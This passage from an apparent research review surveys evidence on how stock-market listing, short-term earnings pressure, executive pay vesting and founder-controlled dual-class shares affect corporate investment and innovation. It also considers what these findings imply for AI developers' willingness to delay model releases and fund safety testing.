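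This finding conflicts less with the Sageworks data than it seems to. In a draft of their paper, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2013) report the same result as Gilje and Taillard when they look only at gas producers. Share prices in that industry react less than usual to earnings news, so Stein's model would predict little short-termism there.

The relationship between ownership and investment can change over time, as it did in American oil drilling. Song (2025), in *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry*, studied about 356,000 wells drilled from 2010 to 2023. Listed and private firms reacted similarly to the oil price until it collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016 on, a $1 rise in the price went with 2.9% more drilling by private firms but only 1.5% more by listed ones. The gap remained when Song compared listed firms with private firms backed by private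 equity, which were unlikely to be short of money.

Shareholders had reason to want companies to limit spending. A dollar invested in listed oil and gas producers at the start of 2010 had grown to only $1.19 by the end of 2019, compared with $3.01 for a dollar in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Song used a language model to classify 15,000 analysts' reports and found that, after the collapse, analysts increasingly praised companies for holding spending down. Song also suggests that large producers may drill less when prices are high to avoid driving up the cost of rigs and crews. Under either explanation, listed firms expanded more slowly because it suited their shareholders.

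In the chemical industry, private firms seem to have timed their investments better than listed ones. Sheen (2020), in *Do Public and Private Firms Behave Differently?*, followed decisions to expand production of seven basic chemicals between 1989 and 2006. Private producers were more likely than listed ones to add capacity before demand rose, and less likely to add it before demand fell. Sheen suggests that listed firms may be too quick to assume a recent boom will continue, or that their managers may have less at stake because they own less of the company. The University of Oregon's *Research highlights how public and private companies differ* also reports evidence that private firms sold plants to listed firms just before a downturn.

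### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less if we separate how much firms invest from how quickly they respond to opportunities. Feldman and colleagues show that a measure without R&D misses an important way in which listed firms invest more, which weakens any claim that private firms invest more overall. The finding that private firms respond more quickly is less affected. Asker and colleagues had R&D data for the listed firms, and adding it narrowed the gap in responsiveness only from 0.091 to 0.082. Including private firms' R&D would close the remaining gap only if those firms cut research when their opportunities improved, which seems unlikely.

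R&D can't explain the disagreement about physical investment, where one study finds that private firms invest nearly twice as much and the other finds no real difference. The samples may be part of the reason. Feldman and colleagues point out that Sageworks covers only the clients of certain accounting firms, whereas every corporation must file a tax return. Tax returns also measure investment differently, by recording the equipment a firm puts into use during the year. The Sageworks measure is the change in the buildings, machinery and equipment a firm owns, so it also rises when a firm buys a competitor's factories and falls when it sells one of its own. Nobody seems to have tried to settle the matter by applying both measures to the same firms.

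How much outside money an industry needs probably matters as well. Listing makes it cheaper to raise capital, but it may also bring pressure for quick results. The cheaper capital may matter more than the pressure where projects are expensive and firms can't fund them from their own profits. *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu, 2017) found that in industries that rely on outside finance, listed firms had more and better patents than comparable private firms. In industries that can fund themselves, listed firms had no clear advantage. Song lists Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios's work on new medical devices among the studies that link listed firms' easier access to capital with product launches.

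Releasing an AI model is more like launching a medical device than drilling a gas well. If the same holds for AI, a stock market listing could bring releases forward by providing the money for them, even if it made nobody less patient.

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *Does Stock Market Listing Impact Investment in Japan?* (French, Fujitani and Yasuda, 2019) examines the question in Japan, where, as Feldman and colleagues note, banks play a larger part in financing companies. American results may not apply where private firms can borrow easily, which matters for developers such as DeepSeek that raise money outside the United States.

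### Firms choose whether to list

All of these comparisons have the same problem. Owners choose whether to list their company on the stock market, and their reasons may also affect how the company invests.

The bias could go in either direction. A firm that is about to expand its research may list to pay for it, and its R&D would then rise even if being listed did not change its managers' behaviour. Feldman and colleagues found that firms raised the R&D share of their investment by about 17 percentage points after going public, an increase that lasted at least ten years. They acknowledge in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), that their results are consistent with firms listing to pay for more research.

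Owners may also prefer to sell shares when prospects look unusually good. Some of those prospects will disappoint, so performance after the listing will tend to fall even if the listing did no harm. Managers who already worry about quarterly profits may be more willing to list. Similarly, if founders who worry about safety avoid the stock market, private AI developers will look more cautious because of their founders' beliefs rather than their ownership structure.

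Asker and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. They first looked at 90 firms that went public between 1990 and 2007 only so that existing owners could sell shares. These firms raised no new money, so the listing mostly changed who owned them. After listing, they invested less and responded less to investment opportunities. They had been more responsive than similar listed firms, but became about as responsive as them. This comparison is cleaner, but the owners still chose when to sell, and Asker and colleagues don't claim that it proves cause and effect.

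Their other approach used an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to list but doesn't otherwise affect its investment. They used the amount of venture capital available in a firm's home state two years after its founding, because venture investors like to invest nearby and the firms they fund are more likely to go public. Listed firms still invested 3.8 percentage points less, although the estimate was imprecise, and they still responded less to opportunities. It is debatable whether early venture capital affects later investment only through listing, because a state that attracted a lot of it in the 1980s may still offer better opportunities twenty years later.

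### Firms that withdrew their offerings

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) makes a more convincing comparison, between American firms that completed an initial public offering and those that filed for one, withdrew it and stayed private. Both groups had wanted to list, so the comparison avoids much of the difference between firms that seek a listing and firms that never do.

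Comparing firms that withdraw with firms that go public would still be unfair, because some withdraw after investors spot something wrong with them. Bernstein used the several weeks between filing and selling the shares, when the firm and its bankers find out what investors will pay. More firms withdraw if the Nasdaq falls during those weeks. A firm can't predict such a fall when it files, and a few bad weeks on the market should have little to do with the quality of its research years later.

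An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose 85% of firms complete their offering when the Nasdaq rises after they file, and 65% do when it falls. Later, patents from the first group average 9 citations each, and patents from the second group average 10. The two groups differ by one citation, but only 20% of firms in the first group listed because the Nasdaq rose. If listing explains the whole difference, it reduced citations at those firms by 1 / 0.20, or 5 per patent.

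According to Asker and colleagues' summary, Bernstein found that going public left the number of patents about the same but made them less novel, judging by how often later patents cited them. Skilled inventors left after the offering, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The newly listed firms also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside, so they kept innovating but relied less on their own original research.

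Difficulty raising private money is unlikely to explain Bernstein's result. A falling market may cause this difficulty for firms that withdrew their offerings, but it would probably hurt their research and make listing look better than it is. It is harder to tell which part of going public caused the decline. A completed offering brings in cash, requires the firm to disclose more and lets inventors sell their shares. Inventors who can then afford to leave may do so even if management is patient.

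The result fits with *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms* (Gao, Hsu and Li, 2018), which compared the patents of listed and private firms from 1997 to 2008. Listed firms' patents built more on existing knowledge, while private firms' patents were broader and more exploratory. Gao and colleagues considered several explanations, including the firms' age and their bosses' attitudes to risk, and concluded that the stock market's shorter horizon was a key factor. The result is also compatible with the tax data, since a firm can spend more on research while choosing safer projects.

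### Owner-run firms and AI developers

The typical private firm in these studies is very unlike OpenAI. Asker and colleagues cite a 2003 Federal Reserve survey in which 94.1% of the larger private firms had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83.2% of them. They expect private firms to face less short-term pressure largely because someone who owns most of a company and runs it has no outside investors to impress.

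A developer with venture funding has outside investors, who usually hope to sell their shares within some years and may make further funding depend on its progress. Fewer than 3,000 of the roughly 5.7 million private firms in the United States in 2010 had venture capital, and Asker and colleagues warn that such firms don't represent private firms in general, so an average over private firms is a poor guide to a venture-funded one. The median private firm in the matched sample was also much smaller, with assets of $64 million, whereas OpenAI raises billions of dollars in a single funding round. DeepSeek's ownership looks more like that of the typical private firm, because its founder is firmly in control, but it too is far larger than the firms in the sample.

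Even if the Sageworks result did apply to AI developers, private ones might not be more willing to delay deployment. Suppose demand for AI agents that write software jumps. A private developer that responds four times as strongly as a listed one will build data centres faster, and it may also hurry its next model to market. Even a patient owner could prefer an early release, since customers who sign up early may stay for years and add to long-run profit.

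Some firms in these studies did hold back. The private chemical makers in Sheen's study were less likely to build just before demand fell, and the listed oil companies in Song's study drilled less than high prices would have justified. In both cases waiting protected the owners' money, so it isn't evidence of concern for other people.

The figures for research spending also don't show what kind of research a firm funds. If a developer moved $100 million from testing models for dangerous abilities to training larger ones, its total R&D would stay the same, and it would look just as committed to the long term as before.

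## Surveys and natural experiments on short-term pressure

Listed and private firms differ in so many ways that comparing them can't fully isolate the effect of the stock market. Some researchers have instead studied only listed firms, where the pressure to raise the share price or meet a profit forecast varies over time. If the same firm cuts long-term investment whenever the pressure rises, its size, industry and history are unlikely to be the reason.

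### What finance chiefs admit

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, at 401 companies and held 20 longer interviews. Their main results come from the 312 companies that identified themselves as listed.

In response to one question, the executives said which legal steps their company might take if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay starting a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would change their accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision.

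Another question described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose financing costs 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the project would leave earnings exactly at analysts' forecast, and at 59% if it would leave them ten cents a share below. The project is equally profitable in both cases, so the difference comes from missing the forecast.

Executives cited the share price and their own careers more often than bonuses as reasons for meeting targets. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one of them said.

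Such answers need some caution because only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Some may have repeated theories they learned in business school. But few people enjoy admitting they would damage their own company, so the true figures could be higher. The survey also gives little idea of how much damage they would do. In a separate question, 78% said they would give up some long-run value to make earnings smoother, but most of them chose "small sacrifice" and only 2% chose a large one.

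Technology companies gave more short-term answers than others. Of the roughly 40 in the sample, 90% said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, compared with 79% of other firms, and 72% said they would delay a project, compared with 53%. But delaying a project saves a company money, whereas an AI developer that delays a release usually loses revenue. A developer about to miss its target might therefore start its next training run late but release its current model on time.

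### When the chief executive's shares vest

Companies often pay their chief executive partly in shares and options that the executive can't sell or use until a set date, when they "vest". As that date approaches, the executive has more reason to care about the current share price. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen used vesting dates to measure short-term pressure in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016). Boards usually set these dates several years in advance, so they should have little to do with how good the company's opportunities are at the time.

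The sample covered 26,724 quarters at American listed companies, using pay data from 2006 to 2010. On average, $785,000 of the chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, though in most quarters none did. When the amount was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock, and investment growth fell. The fall was about $1.8 million a year for a company of median size and, relative to assets, about 11% of average investment.

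Boards might have scheduled the vesting for periods when they expected few good opportunities, but they would have had to predict those periods years ahead. The result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier, and also when they left out grants whose vesting depended on the company's performance.

It is harder to rule out that chief executives were cutting waste. A general drive for efficiency should also have reduced other costs, but Edmans and colleagues found no change in operating costs relative to sales. This evidence is indirect, because they could see how much a company invested but not which projects it dropped. Edmans acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) that even when pay clearly causes an action, it is difficult to show that the action reduces long-term value.

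Chief executives' share sales make the innocent explanations less convincing. In quarters when more equity vested, companies were more likely to tell investors to expect better earnings, and chief executives tended to sell shares just after these announcements. Earnings in those quarters also tended to beat analysts' forecasts narrowly. The average chief executive still had about $5.7 million of unvested equity, which was a good reason not to cut spending too deeply.

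Edmans and colleagues also describe two studies of different events. Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell at companies that brought vesting dates forward because of an accounting change. Flammer and Bansal found that shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay more closely to long-term results improved long-run performance. In all three studies, the companies were listed throughout and only the timing of pay changed, so pay can create short-term pressure separately from any effect of being listed.

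### Just meeting the forecast

Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and the financial press reports whether each company met them. Surprisingly few companies miss by a little. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared companies that narrowly met their forecasts with those that narrowly missed, using about 1,500 firms between 1990 and 2018. The comparison rests on the equation

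X = α + β·e + γ·(e × M) + δ·M + error

X is an outcome such as growth in research spending. The forecast error, e, is actual profit minus forecast profit, as a share of the company's assets. M is 1 if the company met the forecast and 0 if it missed. The terms with β and γ allow X to change gradually as profits rise, so δ measures any jump in X at the forecast.

If companies never adjusted their spending to meet forecasts, δ should be close to zero. Terry's estimate for R&D was −4.4 percentage points, meaning that R&D grew more slowly at companies that just met their forecasts. Their patents also grew more slowly over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear jump. American accounting rules make companies subtract R&D from profit immediately but spread the cost of equipment over several years, so cutting research is a much quicker way to raise this year's profit.

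Safety testing consists largely of staff and computing time, and the cost of both usually reduces profit immediately. A developer trying to meet a profit forecast would therefore have more reason to cut its testing team than to cancel an order for chips, even if both cuts saved the same amount of cash.

Top executives have personal reasons to care about narrow misses. At companies that just met the forecast, their pay was 3.6% higher than at companies that just missed it, and they were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the following year (the average chance was about 12%). But Terry warns that these comparisons don't show what meeting a forecast causes. Companies have some control over whether they meet it, and stronger companies can better withstand a temporary spending cut. The jumps at the forecast are better read as signs that companies adjust their spending to reach it.

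Terry then used a model of the economy to study why boards tolerate this. Managers in the model enjoy running large research programmes, so they spend more on them than shareholders would like. Punishing managers who miss profit targets limits this spending and raises the company's value by about 1%. But other companies and customers also benefit from a company's research, so they lose when it does less. Terry estimates that short-term pressure slows American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers people's welfare by about 1%.

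In this model, patient shareholders would choose short-term targets because most of the harm falls on other people. Research benefits outsiders in the model, but some AI research may also endanger them. If the danger were large enough, short-term pressure that slowed such research could benefit the public, even while making the developer's testing worse.

### Investors who make failure less dangerous

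Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013), in *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, found that companies innovated more when institutions such as pension funds and fund managers owned more of their shares, although professional investors are often blamed for short-term pressure. They followed 803 large American companies from 1991 to 1999 and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited. When institutional ownership was ten percentage points higher, the weighted count was about 7% higher. Research spending was only slightly higher, so most of the difference came from more productive research.

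Institutions might push lazy managers to work harder, or they might protect good managers from losing their jobs when a risky project fails through bad luck, because they watch the company closely enough to recognize bad luck. Aghion and colleagues used competition to test these explanations. Strong rivals already force lazy managers to work, so under the first explanation institutions should matter less in competitive industries, but they mattered more. Boards were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a fall in profit when institutions owned more of the company. Both results fit the job-security explanation.

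Aghion and colleagues used companies' entry into the S&P 500 index to test whether institutional ownership increases innovation or institutions just buy shares in companies that are about to innovate. Many funds buy a company's shares when it joins the index, and the index's managers say they don't choose companies for their investment prospects. Innovation rose with the extra institutional ownership. But ownership by funds that roughly track an index was not linked to innovation, so the benefit seems to depend on owners who study the company.

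The type of owner matters in other studies too. Aghion and colleagues cite Brian Bushee's finding that companies with more institutional owners were less likely to cut research after poor earnings. According to Edmans and colleagues, the same research found that investors who trade on earnings news encourage such cuts. The share of a company that institutions own is therefore a poor measure of short-term pressure unless one also knows how they invest.

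An owner of an AI developer who understands why a release was delayed could protect the chief executive after a bad quarter. Such an owner might equally protect a chief executive whose rushed release went wrong, if the risk had looked reasonable at the time. The patents in this study measure willingness to take technical risks, which isn't always a sign of caution.

### Cancer trials and the patent clock

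A company can neglect long projects even when its managers are patient. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied cancer research, where the length of a clinical trial depends heavily on how ill the patients are. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer tend to be short, because researchers learn fairly quickly whether a drug extends patients' lives. Trials of prevention or of treatments for early cancer take much longer. They found that companies tended to put less research money into projects that needed longer trials.

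Drug companies may underinvest in long-term cancer research because they are too impatient, or because a patent lasts for a fixed time and much of that time can pass before the drug goes on sale. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* also gives the patent explanation, noting that shorter trials leave companies more time to sell a drug under patent.

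Suppose a company patents two drugs just before their trials begin, and each patent lasts 20 years. The first drug takes 5 years to reach patients and the second takes 15. The company can sell the first without competition for 15 years and the second for only 5. Even a company that valued future profit as highly as profit today would prefer the first drug, unless the second earned more than three times as much a year. An impatient company would make the same choice, so the shortage of long trials doesn't prove that companies are impatient.

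Starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale would be one way to separate the two causes. A patient company would then have much less reason to avoid long trials, but an impatient one would still dislike waiting for its money. The cause matters for policy because changing who owns drug companies would do little about a problem that patent law creates.

AI developers face similar time pressure when rivals are close behind. If a new model will lead the market for only six months, a three-month delay uses up half that time. Even a perfectly patient owner would count this as a loss, so here too a hurried release is only weak evidence of impatience.

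### Does it add up to much?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, accepts that some companies sacrifice long-term results for this quarter's but doubts that the American economy suffers much from it. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if the stock market made companies seriously short-sighted, research spending should have declined, and investment should have weakened more in the United States than in countries where stock markets matter less. He finds neither pattern. Investors have also valued technology companies very highly when their expected profits lie far in the future.

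Other broad figures support Roe's view too. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* notes that companies' R&D spending has reached a record and that share prices have been at historic highs relative to earnings. The high prices suggest that investors expect long-term growth, though they could instead reflect too much optimism. But the paper also cites industry studies in which investors' time horizons seem to be shrinking.

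Roe also argues that the economy can make up for one company's mistake, since a private company or a start-up may take on a good project that a listed company abandons. Terry tested a version of this argument by letting private firms without the same conflicts between managers and owners do some of the research in the model. The exact numbers changed, but short-term pressure still had broadly similar effects.

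Terry and Roe disagree less than they seem to. Lowering annual growth by 0.05 percentage points would reduce output by only about 0.25% after five years, which would be hard to see among booms, recessions and changes in technology. National statistics can therefore rule out a large loss more easily than a small, steady one.

Roe's point about replacement is also weaker for AI safety than for investment. A rival can build the data centre that one developer cancelled, but the rival's careful testing won't prevent an accident with another developer's badly tested model. The harm from one hurried release could be very large even if the average listed company plans ahead well.

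Roe also thinks people blame short-termism for problems that have a different cause. For example, even a far-sighted company may pollute, because others bear the damage.

### Pressure without a stock exchange

The pressure in these studies comes from pay, vesting dates and profit targets, all of which unlisted companies can have. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, the 46 private companies answered much as listed ones did. About 86% would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, and 59% would delay a project. They gave different reasons, however. Fewer of them said that meeting targets helped the share price (39%, compared with 82% of listed companies), and more said it helped them meet their loan conditions (70%, compared with 27%) and helped employees earn bonuses (63%, compared with 40%). A developer that borrows heavily to build data centres could face similar pressure from its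 lenders.

Some unlisted technology companies also arrange for staff to sell shares to outside investors. Suppose an executive at an unlisted developer owns $50 million of stock and plans to sell a fifth of it this way next month. If postponing a model lowers the share price by 10%, the executive loses $1 million on the shares sold, even if the price later recovers. An executive at a listed company who can't sell any shares for four years would lose nothing from the same temporary fall, and so would have less reason to oppose the delay.

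Listed companies can also reduce the pressure themselves. Many publish their own earnings forecasts, known as guidance, to steer analysts' expectations. When asked about the profitable project that would make them miss the forecast by ten cents, companies that gave little guidance put the chance of accepting it at 64%, compared with 56% for companies that gave a lot. Companies that are doing well may find it easier to give guidance, so this comparison doesn't prove that stopping guidance would change their decisions.

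Developers may find it particularly hard to delay deployment in the months before a listing. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that private firms manage their earnings before going public. The researchers also cite an experiment by Bhojraj and Libby in which managers about to issue stock favoured projects that would raise short-term earnings over projects that would bring in more cash overall. OpenAI could face this pressure before its planned listing.

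## Founder control and dual-class shares

Profit forecasts and share prices mainly put pressure on managers who can lose their jobs. A founder with most of the votes can miss a forecast and still choose the directors at the next annual meeting. This should make it easier for the founder to order a costly delay, but also to refuse one, because shareholders who wanted more caution couldn't insist on it.

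Most of the evidence comes from companies with dual-class shares. Adams and Ferreira reviewed this evidence in September 2026. In their count, which excludes shell companies and investment vehicles, the dual-class fraction of American offerings rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) puts the 2025 figure above 40%, probably because it includes different kinds of company.

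### Founders with bargaining power

Technology founders account for much of the increase. From 2000 to 2012, technology companies were no more likely than others to list with dual-class shares. From 2013 to 2025, 38% of them did, compared with 23% of other companies. Nearly all of the largest technology companies that go public now have dual-class shares, and in 2025 such companies made up about 95% of the market value of new technology listings.

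Adams and Ferreira describe one likely reason, from research by Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2022). Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had plenty of money to invest in their industry. A founder whose company can easily stay private can make keeping control a condition of listing.

Founders of the most promising companies may be able to demand the most votes, which complicates most comparisons between dual-class companies and others. If they can, dual-class companies will look good at first whether or not the extra votes help.

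Dual-class companies seem to face less short-term pressure. *Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) compared them with similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies had fewer short-term institutional investors, fewer analysts following them and a lower chance of a takeover. They also grew faster and did more research for their size. In Stein's model of short-termism, managers in this position should have less reason to inflate current earnings. But short-term investors may avoid shares with few votes, and fast-growing companies may be better able to insist on issuing them.

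### What control costs the other shareholders

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick built the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002, for *Extreme Governance* (2010). Insiders at these companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights, according to Adams and Ferreira. Companies with a wider gap between the two had a lower Tobin's q, which is a company's market value divided by roughly what its assets cost. In one test that considered votes and cash-flow rights separately, q was higher where insiders had more of the cash-flow rights and lower where they had more of the votes.

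A company's prospects may affect its share structure as well as the other way round, so Gompers and colleagues also used instrumental variables. One was whether the company was named after a person, which makes dual-class shares more likely. But such a name often means that a founder or family is still involved, which can itself affect the company's value. The instruments may also have predicted share structure too weakly to be reliable. With these instruments, the effect of insiders' voting rights almost disappeared, while the effect of their cash-flow rights mostly survived. The harm may therefore come from insiders owning too little rather than controlling too much.

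In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie studied 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 and divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the cash-flow rights. Where this ratio was higher, chief executives earned more, and investors placed less value on the company's cash and its large capital projects. Share prices also reacted worse to acquisitions, yet these companies were less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked. Controlling insiders apparently ignore the share price when they disagree with investors, and they could do the same to keep a model in testing.

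Masulis and colleagues did not use an instrumental variable because they thought no credible one existed, so their results are correlations. Their ratio of votes to ownership also makes it hard to tell which of the two matters. The ratio is about 4.5 at Meta and 2 at SpaceX. Musk has a larger share of the votes than Zuckerberg does, but Meta's ratio is higher because Zuckerberg owns a much smaller share of his company.

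*Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation* (Lel, Netter and colleagues, 2025) examines how the whole stock market reacted to regulatory events, rather than comparing companies that had chosen different structures. Risk-adjusted returns rose when an event made dual-class shares less likely and fell when it made them more likely. Investors on the whole seem to expect such shares to cost them money.

A founder's decision can cost investors money and still benefit the public. Finance researchers use the term "private benefits of control" for what a controller gains at the other owners' expense, such as high pay or a pet project. A founder who gave up $1 billion of the company's profit to prevent an accident that would harm the public would also lower the company's value. Kim and colleagues briefly mention that a founder's private benefits may come from "altruistic preferences". Evidence that founder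 control lowers a company's value therefore can't show whether the founder was selfish or careful.

### A premium that fades

Investors may have good reason to accept dual-class shares in a young company. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, describe the value of a dual-class company with an equation that, slightly rearranged, is

Q(dual) = Q(single) + V − A

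Secure control protects value from a founder's vision and leadership that would otherwise be lost, but it also has a cost, because it lets the founder pursue private interests. Cremers and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as the founder carries out the original plans, and the cost to grow as the founder sells shares but keeps the votes.

The 2022 working paper *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* matched 563 companies that listed with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019 to single-class companies of similar size and profitability. The companies in each pair were in the same industry and listed within two years of each other. At the end of the listing year, Tobin's q, a measure of company valuation, averaged 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. After further adjustments, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a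 discount of about 0.2 in q from the seventh. The timing is approximate, since two of the paper's three robustness tests showed a discount only from the ninth year.

Only dual-class companies with founder-managers younger than 49 had the early premium, and the discount in years seven and eight appeared mainly where the wedge had widened. Both results fit the equation, but Cremers and colleagues accept another explanation. Companies that investors are excited about may be able to demand dual-class shares, and the excitement may then wear off.

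Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long?* (2019) found a similar pattern in data from 1971 to 2015. It also reported that, relative to single-class companies, dual-class companies became less innovative, less productive and less responsive to investment opportunities as they aged.

Kim and Michaely have since revised part of this with Doron Levit. They followed 186 companies that switched to dual-class shares and 224 that gave them up, and compared each group with companies that didn't switch. Adopting dual-class shares raised q by 0.21, and the gain disappeared within about ten years. But citations to the companies' patents rose and stayed higher, which reverses the 2019 finding on innovation. Some of the reversal may be due to patents they added, which a standard database had disproportionately missed for dual-class companies. They cite Baran, Forst and Via (2023), who also found more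 patenting at companies with a wider wedge.

Companies choose when to switch to dual-class shares, so Kim and colleagues ran another test using a New York Stock Exchange rule. Until 1986 the exchange required one vote per share, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq allowed dual-class shares. Companies on those two exchanges that switched in the early 1980s gained about 0.28 in q relative to similar companies on the New York exchange that hadn't switched. This is evidence that switching itself raised q, but it comes from only 22 companies.

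Kim and colleagues explain the gain in value and its later loss through the founder's effort. Founders work harder if they know that shareholders can't dismiss them once the hardest work is done. In return, the founder takes a growing fraction of the company's cash flow:

b = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

Here t is the number of years, φ is the largest fraction the founder can take, and τ sets how quickly the founder's fraction rises towards φ. If φ is 20% and τ is 0.1, both invented values, the founder takes about 2% after one year, 10% after seven and 17% after twenty. At first the extra effort is worth more than the founder takes, but later it is worth less.

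The finding about investment held only in a narrower form. Kim and colleagues looked at companies with weak sales growth, which might be expected to cut back. Among those listed for more than 12 years, investment followed q less closely at dual-class companies than at single-class ones, probably because founders dislike shrinking what they have built. Younger companies showed no such difference. An AI founder with the same reluctance might keep funding a training run that other owners would have stopped, but might also protect a safety team from cuts in a bad year.

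### Sunset clauses

Several law professors and a former member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission have argued that dual-class shares should expire. Under a sunset clause, they convert into ordinary shares on a fixed date or after an event such as the founder's departure.

Without such a clause, a founder has little reason to give up control. Suppose ending unequal votes would make a $1 trillion company worth 5% more. A founder with 13.5% of the equity would gain $6.75 billion but lose control, while the other shareholders would gain the remaining $43.25 billion. Kim and Michaely found that of 373 dual-class companies that listed between 1994 and 2015, only 56 had moved to a single class.

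About two-thirds of dual-class companies had a sunset clause, but most of these clauses took effect only if insiders sold or transferred enough of their shares, which insiders can avoid doing. Only 6.4% of companies had a clause with a time limit, such as Yelp's seven-year limit. Oxford Law Blogs (2025), summarising research by Tallarita, also reports that most companies choose either perpetual control or loose, event-based clauses.

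Cremers and colleagues favour a vote by outside shareholders seven years after listing. Kim and Michaely supported time limits in 2019, but they are more doubtful in their newer paper with Levit. In its model, founders who expect to lose control work less hard from the start. Kim and colleagues also found that when companies unified their shares, q fell at those without sunset clauses but didn't change at those with them. This fits the idea that the clauses had already weakened the founders' incentives.

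A time limit on dual-class shares could also affect safety delays. A founder who faces a vote next year has good reason to keep the share price high until then, and dual-class shares are supposed to remove that pressure. Expiry would make the company more careful only if the other shareholders cared more about accidents than the founder did.

### Are founders harder to remove?

Dual-class shares seem to protect chief executives less than critics suppose. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) followed 79 venture-backed companies with dual-class shares and matched each to two single-class companies. The median time from listing to the chief executive's departure was 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the single-class companies.

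Takeovers explain the gap in chief executive turnover. Buyers acquired 32% of the single-class companies but only 16% of the dual-class ones. Excluding takeovers, a chief executive's chance of leaving in a given year was 7.0% at dual-class companies and 7.6% at single-class ones. Aran and colleagues estimate that poor performance caused 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most departures at dual-class companies came well before any sunset clause took effect.

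Adams and Ferreira reached a similar result with a larger sample. They estimate that founders who run dual-class companies stay for 7.25 of the first ten years after listing, compared with 7.12 years at single-class companies. Being a founder made more difference than the type of shares, adding about 1.1 years in the two groups combined. Even so, Aran and Pollman point out in *Ousted* that companies have pushed out a substantial number of founders.

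These averages may not apply to someone like Zuckerberg. Nobody can vote out a founder who holds a majority of the votes, but many chief executives of dual-class companies never had that much control. In a sample of offerings from 1988 to 2017 that Adams and Ferreira describe, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of dual-class companies. Aran and colleagues found no link between a chief executive's voting power and the chance that the executive would leave, but their sample of 79 companies may have been too small to detect one.

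The lower rate of takeovers may matter more for delaying deployment than the length of a founder's tenure, because the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales describe works through hostile bids. But dual-class shares don't always mean fewer takeovers. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) studied 142 companies that adopted them between 1978 and 1998. Buyers had acquired about half by 2004, the same rate as for comparable single-class companies.

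### Different controllers, same shares

The controller of a dual-class company can be a person or another company. When Intel listed the driving-technology company Mobileye in 2022, it kept high-vote shares carrying about 99% of the votes. Intel, which has its own shareholders and board, therefore controls Mobileye, while Mark Zuckerberg personally controls Meta. Corporate parents controlled about 22% of the dual-class companies in the 1988 to 2017 sample.

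Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2023) of large American companies between 2001 and 2017, which found that founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies. Outside shareholders in these family-controlled companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family. Dual-class companies without a controlling family showed no such gain. Researchers who ignore family control could therefore mistake its effect for an effect of dual-class shares. The controller's skill also matters. Cremers and colleagues cite Fahlenbrach (2009) as evidence that capable founders can add value long after a company lists.

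In *The Wrong Comparison*, David Reeb, a co-author of the study of family companies, says that suppliers and employees can trust a company's promises more when a family has tied its wealth and name to it for decades. That long horizon is a reason to expect patience. But suppliers and employees can stop dealing with a company that breaks its word, and most victims of an AI accident could not, because they would have had no dealings with the developer.

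Other scholars address harm to outsiders more directly. Lund argues in *Family Firms and the Linking Benefits of Control and Corporate Purpose* that shareholder votes combine people's preferences less reliably than many assume, so a controller can make a company's decisions more coherent. Pacces writes in *Controlling shareholders and sustainable corporate governance* (2024) that large institutional investors can't commit to low-carbon innovation because it is uncertain and unprofitable in the short term. Adams and Ferreira list Pacces among those who hope that powerful, visionary chief executives will take on such problems, though this depends on having a controller who wants to.

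### A wider range of outcomes

If controlling founders have different goals, founder control should make companies differ more from one another. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) found that chief executives have a greater effect on performance when they are more powerful, with the strongest evidence for founders. In their survey, Adams and Ferreira suggest that a founder's impact while in office may matter more than how long the founder stays.

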